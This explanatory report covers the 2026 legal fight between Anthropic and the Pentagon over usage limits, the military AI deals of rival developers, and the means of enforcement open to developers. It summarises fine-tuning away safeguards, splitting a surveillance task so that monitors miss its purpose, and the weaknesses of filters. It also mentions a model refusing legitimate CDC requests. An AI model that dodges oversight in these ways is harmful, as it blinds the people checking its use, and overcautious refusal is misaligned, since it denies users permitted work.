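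Suppose a developer trains its model never to select a human target, publishes this and tells the Pentagon before the sale. On the majority's reading, the developer has manipulated the product by skilfully arranging how the model operates, and has denied a function because the model declines to do something. Henderson would say that the developer has been honest about what it is selling and that the Pentagon can buy something else. She reads "manipulate" as requiring "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

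The majority's best evidence is the change in wording between the two statutes. Congress wrote "an adversary" and "subvert" in 2010 but "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, and judges tend to assume that such changes are deliberate. The supplier's motive also makes no difference to a soldier whose software rejects an instruction in combat.

Henderson's best evidence is the rest of the list. Sabotage and malicious code are the work of enemies and criminals, so a reader would normally expect "otherwise manipulate" to cover more acts of the same kind. If "manipulate" covered all skilful control of a product, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. The definition would also take in ordinary engineering, because every developer arranges how its model operates and every model declines some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that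 Congress's own statements describe different threats from those the majority found using a dictionary. Henderson's reading seems more natural. "Any person" need not remove the element of bad intent, since it could simply extend the definition beyond foreign states to criminals and disloyal employees.

### What the ruling means for developers that can enforce their terms

Henderson also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor "willing and able" to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Openly enforcing a contract would then be the danger that the statute exists to prevent. Any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

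Outsiders have more reason to trust a limit if the developer can refuse or withdraw service, but that power also lets an official find that the developer may "deny" a function. A developer could try to look safer to officials by giving up every means of enforcement, but its limit would then depend on the customer's good faith.

Giving up control over deployed models would probably not be enough. Anthropic has no such control on Pentagon systems, and the majority relied instead on its influence over the next version. Every company that trains its own models has that influence. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to rivals' models. The main legal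 difference between Anthropic and a rival that accepts "any lawful use" is therefore that Anthropic is willing to insist on limits.

A developer may still insist on limits, because the majority did not declare usage restrictions unlawful, strike out the two bans or order Anthropic to sell anything. But the majority allowed the Pentagon to exclude a developer that refuses to drop its limits, and an excluded developer loses sales both to the Pentagon and to defence contractors for Pentagon systems. A company with a large commercial business can absorb that loss, but a start-up that sells mainly to the military probably cannot, so it has little hope of holding out for any term the Pentagon strongly dislikes.

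### Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech?

The two courts also reached opposite conclusions about retaliation. Both accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the government had done so because of that speech.

The D.C. Circuit's majority inferred from the order of events that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused its terms. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces an extract in which Katsas noted that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January and acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term on 26 February. Katsas gave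 little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, since Hegseth mainly complained about access to the model. Henderson did not decide the question because she thought the exclusion was unlawful under the statute itself.

Lin drew the opposite inference from much the same events. The two bans had been in force for two years without trouble, so Anthropic's refusal to drop them could hardly explain a sudden loss of trust. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael's memorandum stated that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also cut the company off from agencies with no national security role, though it did not need to do so to protect military systems.

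Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused a contract term and publicly criticized the government, so the timing of officials' later actions cannot settle whether the refusal or the criticism prompted them. Michael's memorandum cites both. When motives are mixed, the result depends heavily on who has to prove what. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, whereas the majority required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion.

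One step in Lin's reasoning is doubtful. Government lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. But officials can worry about a risk and still accept it. Lin herself thought it plausible that they would have quietly signed a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. Her argument from the breadth of the measures is much stronger, but it applies mainly to the orders covering civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from Pentagon systems.

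The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. In August the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. It held that the government must normally give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before it applies such a label. Lin relied on that decision and found no emergency that excused the Pentagon from those steps.

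Five weeks after the *Hesai* decision, the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly. It also held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. Responding afterwards is a poor substitute for a hearing beforehand. Hegseth had announced on 27 February that his decision was final, and officials are less likely to change their minds after committing themselves in public.

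### Where the appeals stand

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent. If the ruling stands, Anthropic contends, American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

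In November, while the petition was still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case because in three major disputes since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. A decision to rehear the case would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force unless the court also suspended it.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government can also appeal Lin's August ruling to the Ninth Circuit. Bot Mutiny mentioned no such appeal in mid-October, but cited a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation while the D.C. Circuit kept to its own view, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to resolve the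 disagreement.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, can force a supplier to keep dealing with the government, whereas the other tools all end or narrow those dealings. The President may require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual up to a year in prison. A company that obeys does not have to pay damages to customers whose contracts it breaks as a result.

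Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act to take Claude without its restrictions. A discussion on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treated this as a potential use of the Act. It is uncertain whether the Act allows this, and that may depend on exactly what the government orders.

The government might demand the existing model on new terms. The two bans applied to Claude Gov only by contract, so the Pentagon would not have needed new software. The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could have replied that the President's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary overrides a supplier's standard terms.

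The government might instead demand a new model trained without certain refusals. The Act is usually used to move an order to the front of the queue, and the regulations let a supplier reject orders for things it does not supply. Anthropic would probably also have argued that the government was compelling speech, since training determines what a model will say. No court has ruled on either kind of order. A developer could sue over such an order, but it might have to comply while the case went on.

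The threat later weakened the government's case. Lin treated it as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur, since nobody would force an enemy to supply the army with software. But compulsion threatens a usage restriction more than exclusion does. An excluded developer loses money but keeps its models out of the use it objected to, while a developer forced to deliver without restrictions loses both the limit and the option to withdraw.

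### What European procurement law would allow

A public buyer in the European Union could also insist on an "any lawful use" term and reject a bid from a supplier that did not accept it, as long as it treated all bidders alike. It could go further in defence purchasing, where the EU's 2009 procurement directive lets a buyer exclude a bidder that lacks the reliability needed to rule out risks to the state's security. The buyer may rely on any evidence, including protected intelligence, and according to the directive's preamble such risks can come from features of the product. The provision does not expressly require bad intent, and neither does FASCSA as the D.C. Circuit's majority read it.

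The differences are mostly in scope and procedure. A European buyer normally excludes a company only from the contract it is awarding, and the exclusion has to be proportionate. After choosing a winner, the buyer generally has to wait at least ten days before signing, so that a losing bidder can ask a national review body to suspend the award. Nothing in the directive would let a defence minister forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier.

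Governments can avoid these rules in some cases. The directive does not cover contracts for intelligence activities, and the EU treaties let a member state set aside procurement law to protect its essential security interests in the arms trade. The EU's Court of Justice reads that exception narrowly and expects the state to prove that it needed the exception. An American developer would also be in a weaker position than a European one, because member states may decide whether to let bidders from outside the EU compete for defence contracts.

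## What have other AI developers agreed to, and what happens when rivals fill the gap?

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic only if other companies would sell it models on its terms, and by 1 May 2026 eight had agreed to. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chip maker NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection. All eight agreed to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The announcement gives no other terms, and in July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that Congress had asked for details and received none. Outsiders therefore know about these deals mainly from the parts OpenAI chose to publish and what journalists learned about Google and xAI.

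### Three deals

xAI signed first. On 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a defence official confirmed that the military could use xAI's model Grok in classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Officials did not think Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude, and they admitted that replacing one with the other would be hard, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. At that point xAI probably did more for the Pentagon's bargaining position than for its analysts.

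OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also kept control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards that run alongside the model. It runs the model in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and its security-cleared staff work with the government's users. On 2 March it announced that the two sides had added stricter language on surveillance.

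In late April, Google extended a $200 million Pentagon contract to cover classified work. It agreed to "all lawful use" and to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which drew partly on reporting by The Information. The deal reportedly gives Google no veto over how the Pentagon uses the Gemini model, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). Google told Axios that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

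| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses named | Surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons, some high-stakes decisions | Surveillance and autonomous weapons, in terms that critics call non-binding | None known |
| Does the limit go beyond existing law? | Probably yes for bought data, mostly no for weapons | Apparently not | No |
| Who interprets it? | The government first, though OpenAI decides what its safeguards block | The government | The government |
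| Developer's remedy | Ending the contract, or blocking a use with its own safeguards | No veto | None known |

### How much do the weapons terms forbid?

OpenAI's contract is narrower than its red line. It bars the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...", so it allows a weapon to choose its own targets if Pentagon policy does. There may not be many cases where human control is required. As Warren pointed out, no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not the same as a human decision before every strike.

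OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, and the contract covers only the cloud. That argument is reasonable for a drone that must keep flying after losing its radio link, but weaker for a system that stays in contact with a data centre and could receive its targets from there.

Google's phrase "appropriate human oversight" leaves just as much open. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" because an operator without a few seconds to think may approve whatever the machine proposes. Google's public statement would allow a review shorter than five seconds if the Pentagon considered it appropriate.

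### Could the Pentagon still analyse bought data about Americans?

Data brokers sell location records from millions of phones, and US law largely lets agencies buy them. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy or use such data. A contract that forbids only illegal surveillance still allows agencies to buy and use this data.

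OpenAI's first version had that weakness. It banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and tied even that ban to existing legal authorities. An official could argue that any monitoring under an internal rule is constrained, and that information advertisers can buy is not private.

The language added in March is much better. It bans "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, and expressly includes the use of "commercially acquired" personal data. This appears to forbid something the law allows, the kind of limit the Pentagon was telling Anthropic no supplier could set. OpenAI announced the change on 2 March, the date on Michael's memorandum calling Anthropic a threat to national security. Warren later asked Hegseth whether he had offered other companies terms withheld from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have found the concession easier because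 OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" and was presenting the ban as a clarification.

That presentation could also help the Pentagon's lawyers argue that the ban goes no further than applicable laws do, because the new language opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". The express mention of bought data makes this argument difficult, but not hopeless.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a second gap. Suppose analysts ask the model to search the location records of ten million phones for people who met a foreign agent. The model would have to process the movements of many Americans, but the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only the agent. Warren asked whether the eight contracts allow such "incidental" surveillance.

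OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Until such an agreement is signed, this may protect Americans more than the wording of the ban, because it keeps the model away from the agencies most likely to want it for surveillance. Warren asked Hegseth, among other things, whether OpenAI's terms in May were still the same as in February.

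### What does a promise to obey the law add?

Much of OpenAI's contract repeats duties that the Pentagon already has, but those terms still give the developer a remedy of its own. People who suspect the government of spying on them illegally often cannot get a court to hear the case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. A developer whose contract forbids illegal surveillance doesn't need to show that it was spied on, because the illegal use breaches a promise made to it.

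OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement after a breach, "as with any contract". But standard federal contract terms require a supplier to keep working until a dispute is settled. OpenAI's right to terminate therefore depends on its own contract, and the excerpts it published contain no termination clause.

A contract term that restates the law can also fix it at a certain date, so that later loosening of the law does not expand what the customer may do. OpenAI says its contract does this by referring to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports the claim. It cites the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 by date, but only in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons depends on what "Department policy" requires, with no date given. The surveillance statutes appear with the years Congress first passed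 them, but lawyers routinely cite statutes that way without meaning to exclude amendments.

The difference could soon matter because the President has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If a new edition required less human control, OpenAI would argue that the old standard still bound the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would answer that its policy no longer "requires human control". The published text better supports the Pentagon's argument.

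OpenAI's control over its safeguards probably enforces its limits better than any of this wording. But that control also puts the company at risk of exclusion, because the D.C. Circuit reads FASCSA as allowing officials to exclude a supplier that could "deny" a function. Google reduced that risk by agreeing to adjust its settings on request, but it also gave up most of its means of enforcing a limit.

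### Did civilian agencies adopt "any lawful use"?

Besides the broad licence, the General Services Administration's March draft for civilian contracts also provided that a model "must not refuse" to produce an output because of its supplier's "discretionary policies" (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The supplier would not have had to retrain the model, so presumably it would have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policies but could have left in place the refusals that came from training.

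The June draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Under that wording, an agency that buys a chatbot to draft letters could not use it to search immigration files without a new order. But agencies write their own orders, and Venable advised AI providers concerned about particular uses to watch how broadly each order is written.

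The GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October as an interim policy, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reviewed the main changes since June and mentioned no return to the March licence, so civilian rules do not appear to have adopted the "any lawful use" term. They still favour the government, because the clause overrides any contractor policy or commercial agreement that conflicts with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If an order includes work that the supplier's usage policy forbids, the supplier will probably lose the dispute.

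Officials may have other ways to put pressure on a supplier. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise objectivity, and the government may test the models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". He thought the final text left less room for this than earlier drafts did.

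Civilian agencies have meanwhile gone back to buying from Anthropic. The GSA had suspended Claude on its own AI service, but eight months later, in October, it expanded its agreement with the company, offering agencies 40 per cent off usage charges with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

### How did developers' policies change before 2026?

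Developers had been dropping their general objections to military work for two years before Hegseth wrote his memorandum, and the 2026 dispute was about the few specific uses that were still restricted. OpenAI's public policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. In November 2024 Meta, whose terms for its Llama models forbade military use, made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google abandoned a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic also granted selected agencies exceptions to its restrictions.

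Google had made its pledge in 2018 after employees protested, and several resigned, over Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google also decided not to renew its contract for the project. The episode made the company wary of defence work in general, according to Fortune (2026).

A similar protest failed in 2026. More than 560 employees published a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, and news of the deal broke within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The protest probably failed partly because the staff had less to withhold. In 2018 the Pentagon needed Google's engineers to build something, whereas Gemini already existed and mainly had to be installed on a new network.

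Google still turns down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Refusing to build a weapon is a firmer limit than forbidding a customer to turn a finished model into one, because the developer does not have to rely on the customer's word.

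The effect of customer pressure is harder to judge. OpenAI tightened its surveillance language three days after reaching its deal. It said it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible", but the speed of the change suggests that public criticism contributed. If so, outside critics won a more specific concession from OpenAI than Google's staff won from their employer.

Even the successful protest of 2018 did not end Maven. Other contractors took over the work, and by 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude for it.

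### When is it worth keeping a limit?

Leaving conscience aside, a developer under pressure has reason to keep a usage restriction if

> cost of giving in > value of the contract + (chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation)

If a developer gives in to the government's demands, it may lose staff, customers, and the trust of people who believed its earlier promises. If it refuses, it loses the contract, and the government may punish it, for example by designating it a supply-chain risk.

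In an illustrative example, a developer has a contract worth $100 million in profit. If it gives in, it expects to lose $150 million through departing staff, $200 million through departing customers and $50 million through lost trust, or $400 million altogether. Retaliation would cost it $1 billion.

| Situation (illustrative figures) | Cost of giving in | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
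| 20% chance of retaliation | $400 million | $100 million + $200 million = $300 million | Keep the limit |
| 40% chance of retaliation | $400 million | $100 million + $400 million = $500 million | Give in |
| 20% chance, with a willing rival | $250 million | $300 million | Give in |

The developer changes its mind when the chance of retaliation passes 30 per cent. The government can get this result with a believable threat, without punishing anyone or offering a large contract. In the second row, the threat accounts for four-fifths of the cost of refusing.

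Court rulings change these figures for every developer. Judge Lin's decision lowers the expected loss from retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit's makes retaliation more likely to succeed. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Staff and customers can punish a retreat only if they hear about it, so a developer that keeps quiet to avoid retaliation can give in later more easily, and outsiders have less reason to believe in its limit.

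Some developers will keep a limit even when it loses them money because their leaders believe in it. Anthropic's refusal is some evidence of such conviction, though the company may also have expected to win in court or gain customers elsewhere. Outsiders have even less evidence for judging a developer that has never faced such a threat.

### What changes when a rival is willing?

The last row of the table adds a competitor that accepts "any lawful use". Some of the developer's staff and customers may then object less to giving in, since the government will get what it wants anyway. If that lowers the cost of giving in from $400 million to $250 million, the developer drops a limit it would otherwise have kept, even though it has lost no commercial customers to the rival.

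Refusing while competitors sign can also help a company, because it stands out and may attract engineers and customers who care about the issue. Having a substitute lets the government punish the first supplier with less harm to itself, but also gives it less need to. Warren cited reports that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements with new suppliers would pressure Anthropic to drop its reservations.

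Refusal may still not prevent the forbidden use. In another example with invented figures, suppose an agency wants to sort bought data about citizens, and the programme is worth running if a model classifies at least 80 per cent of the records correctly. The developer's model classifies 95 per cent correctly and its rival's 90 per cent. If the developer refuses, the agency uses the rival's model and accepts a few more mistakes.

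Suppose there is also an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, and it reaches 85 per cent. The agency can go ahead even if both companies refuse, and it may save money. The model's licence might forbid surveillance, but its maker has no account to suspend and cannot recall a downloaded copy. The first developer's refusal has kept its own product out of the programme and may have protected its reputation, but the agency still surveils the citizens in the data set.

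But if the programme needed 93 per cent accuracy, the refusal would stop it until a competitor caught up. A single developer's limit therefore has the most effect on uses that only the best models can handle, while that developer stays ahead.

The Pentagon's experience fits this fairly well, since it found willing suppliers almost at once but needed about seven months to replace Claude.

Open-weight models have so far played a smaller part. The Pentagon announced an agreement in May with Reflection, which DW describes as a start-up making open-source AI, but the company had yet to release a model publicly when Warren wrote in July. For civilian contractors, the GSA's final clause relaxes its rules on foreign control for fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but Will notes that this exception does not cover models with only open weights.

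One company's refusal may also help its rivals bargain. OpenAI was negotiating as the Pentagon was cutting off the best model it had for classified work, and OpenAI obtained the language on bought data within days. Google signed two months later, when the Pentagon had more choice, and reportedly on looser terms. Two deals are too few to establish a pattern, and Google may simply have asked for less.

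Google and OpenAI say they hold the same red lines that Anthropic was excluded for defending. If all three had insisted on the same enforceable terms, the Pentagon would have had far fewer alternative suppliers. But competitors who agree on terms of sale risk breaking antitrust law.

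## Can a developer detect or block a forbidden use after deployment?

A developer's ability to detect and respond to a breach of its terms depends mainly on whose computers run the model. The developer may run it, a cloud provider may run it on a classified network, or the customer may hold the weights (the model's trained parameters) and run the model on its own machines.

### Three ways to run a model

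Suppose an analyst at an agency gives a model a file of phone locations and asks which of the owners attended a protest.

| | Developer's own systems | Cloud provider's classified network | Weights held by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the request? | The agency and usually the developer | The agency, and others only if the contract provides for it | The agency |
| Who can update the model? | The developer, at any time | The developer supplies a new model, and the government and the cloud provider approve it | The agency, which can also retrain it |
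| Who can stop service? | The developer | The agency or the cloud provider | The agency |
| How would the developer learn of a breach? | From its own monitoring | From the customer, the cloud provider or a leak, unless it has staff or safeguards there | From the customer or a leak |

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, an automatic filter can read each request and block it or flag it for staff. Staff can then look at the account's earlier requests, ask the customer for an explanation and suspend the account the same day. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the developer sees only what passes through the model. It does not learn, for example, whether an analyst later gave a list of names to the police or deleted it.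 Some customers also negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no copy of their requests.

A classified network is separate from the public internet. The developer hands over a finished model, the cloud provider installs it in a data centre reserved for secret work, and analysts' requests never leave the network. Amazon is Claude's cloud provider for classified work. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, declared that the company could supply updates only if both the government and the cloud provider approved, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Amazon could presumably shut down the machines, but it has little reason to risk its own Pentagon business over another company's usage policy.

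A developer can negotiate for more oversight than Anthropic had. OpenAI has its own safeguards and cleared staff on the Pentagon's classified cloud, so it might notice a request that Anthropic would have missed. In an internal memo published by The Information, a technology news site, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". But he was writing about a rival that had just signed with the Pentagon, Anthropic's own customer, and outsiders cannot test safeguards on a classified network to see whether he was right.

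A developer loses control of a model once it delivers the weights to the customer. Ordinary software has long worked this way, and Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it has no "visibility into how customers use our software on their own servers". Some government laboratories want AI on similar terms. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

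A customer with the weights can also train the developer's safeguards away. In 2023 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this through OpenAI's service, where the company could have inspected the examples. If a customer trained a model on its own machines, the developer would not see the examples.

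### The means of enforcement

Developers train models to decline certain requests. This is the only safeguard that travels with the model, so it works without anyone watching, even on a classified network or a ship with no connection. But the model can assess a request only from the text it receives. Claude declined legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a model may answer a harmful request phrased as routine office work. An agency can also tell the model that a judge has approved a search, and the model can't check whether that is true.

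Developers can screen use automatically by having a second, usually smaller model read requests and answers. This model needs little enough computing power to check everything, but most of its alarms are false because forbidden uses are rare. If an agency sent a million requests a day, and 100 of them belonged to a forbidden surveillance programme, a filter that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to read roughly 112 flagged requests, on average, to find each forbidden one, and would need a security clearance to do so on a classified network.

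The 90 real alarms would be easier to spot if they all came from one office. To see that pattern, an investigator needs logs of who asked for what and when. Logs can reveal a programme months after it began, but the party that holds them controls access to them.

Cleared employees on site can learn things that a filter can't detect, such as which office keeps asking for help and what its staff talk about at lunch. But they work under the customer's secrecy rules. An employee who discovers a breach may not be legally allowed to tell a manager who lacks a clearance, let alone a journalist. The government can also force the employee off the project by withdrawing their clearance.

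A developer could ask for audit rights, which would let it or an outside firm inspect records of use. Businesses often let software suppliers audit how many licences they use. An intelligence agency would have to reveal secrets to the auditor, and would probably insist on choosing which records to produce. An auditor with a specific allegation can still make progress by asking for particular files, but one with only a general suspicion will probably find little, because requests to the model that break a usage restriction can look just like those that don't.

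### Why a model may be unable to tell what a task is for

The analyst who wants the names of protesters does not have to ask for them. The same job can go to the model as four separate requests:

1. Write a program that joins two tables by device number.
2. Find the place where each device spends most nights.
3. Match those places to postal addresses.
4. List the devices that were inside a given square on a given afternoon.

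A delivery company might make any of these requests. If the analyst makes them in separate conversations and adds the names afterwards in a spreadsheet, the agency gets a surveillance tool without the analyst mentioning surveillance in any request. The analyst isn't necessarily hiding anything, since large organisations routinely divide work this way.

A developer might work out what the four requests were for if it saw them all in one account, but not if the agency sent two of them to another company's model or ran them on an open-weight model it hosted itself.

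Whether a use breaks either of Anthropic's two bans also depends on facts that may never reach the model. A search may or may not be surveillance of Americans, depending on whose phones are in the file, and the file may contain only numbers. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens after the model labels an object as a tank. An officer may review the label before anyone fires, or the system may fire by itself, but the model's output is the same in both cases.

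AI agents may make a customer's purpose somewhat easier to detect. An agent carries out a long task with tools and little supervision, so it may open the files, write the program and read the results in one session. Its log then contains much more evidence of the purpose than a log of single questions would. But the customer still writes the instructions and decides which files the agent can open.

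Journalists, courts and campaigners sometimes catch an ordinary company's misuse when the supplier misses it, but secrecy keeps most of them away from classified work. People under secret surveillance do not know to complain, and an official who gives the records to a reporter risks prison. Inspectors general and some committees of Congress may examine classified programmes but can publish little about them. They also look mainly for illegality and waste, so it is left to the supplier to detect lawful uses that its contract forbids, and an "any lawful use" contract forbids none.

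### Models adapted for classified work

The public knows most about Claude Gov, because Anthropic had to describe it in court. When the company announced the models in June 2025, it said they refuse less when handling classified information. So it had deliberately relaxed one of its own safeguards, which was sensible because an analyst who studies terrorist plots needs a model that will discuss them.

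Claude Gov keeps some of the commercial version's protections, but its monitor can only record, not block a request or change an answer. Before each new model is deployed, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with set baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Much less is public about the versions that OpenAI and Google supply.

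Emil Michael described Claude very differently in his memorandum of 2 March, writing that the company could disable it or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and "degrade as new data is introduced".

Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to deployed models. The Pentagon's record did not outline how the company could reach one, and the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account. Ramasamy had declared that there was no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that the company's staff could not log into a Pentagon system. A deployed model also does not learn from new data, so it stays the same until someone replaces it. The Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic technology for tampering, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. Lin concluded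 that the memorandum rested on a "core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected if asked.

By the July hearing, the government was relying only on the risk of hidden flaws in future versions. Its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). That is a fair description of the technology and a reason to test each new model thoroughly. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

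Her finding rests on Anthropic's sworn account, which the government did not challenge and no independent engineer appears to have checked. It covers only models deployed on Pentagon systems, not the commercial version of Claude. In court, the company's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it had no technical means of enforcing its two bans.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

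In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, over a suspected breach of Microsoft's terms. Anthropic could not have done the same on the Pentagon's classified systems. Microsoft was mostly selling the unit storage, not a language model, but like an AI developer, it had difficulty knowing what a secretive customer was doing.

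Leaks revealed the use. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and a cache of internal Microsoft documents. In late 2021, the intelligence unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan air strikes and find grounds for arrests, and several said it had also prevented attacks on Israelis.

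A few months earlier, in May 2025, Microsoft had announced that a review prompted by complaints from employees and the public had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. The company warned that it could not see what happened on the ministry's own servers or on other companies' clouds. But according to several sources, the calls were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

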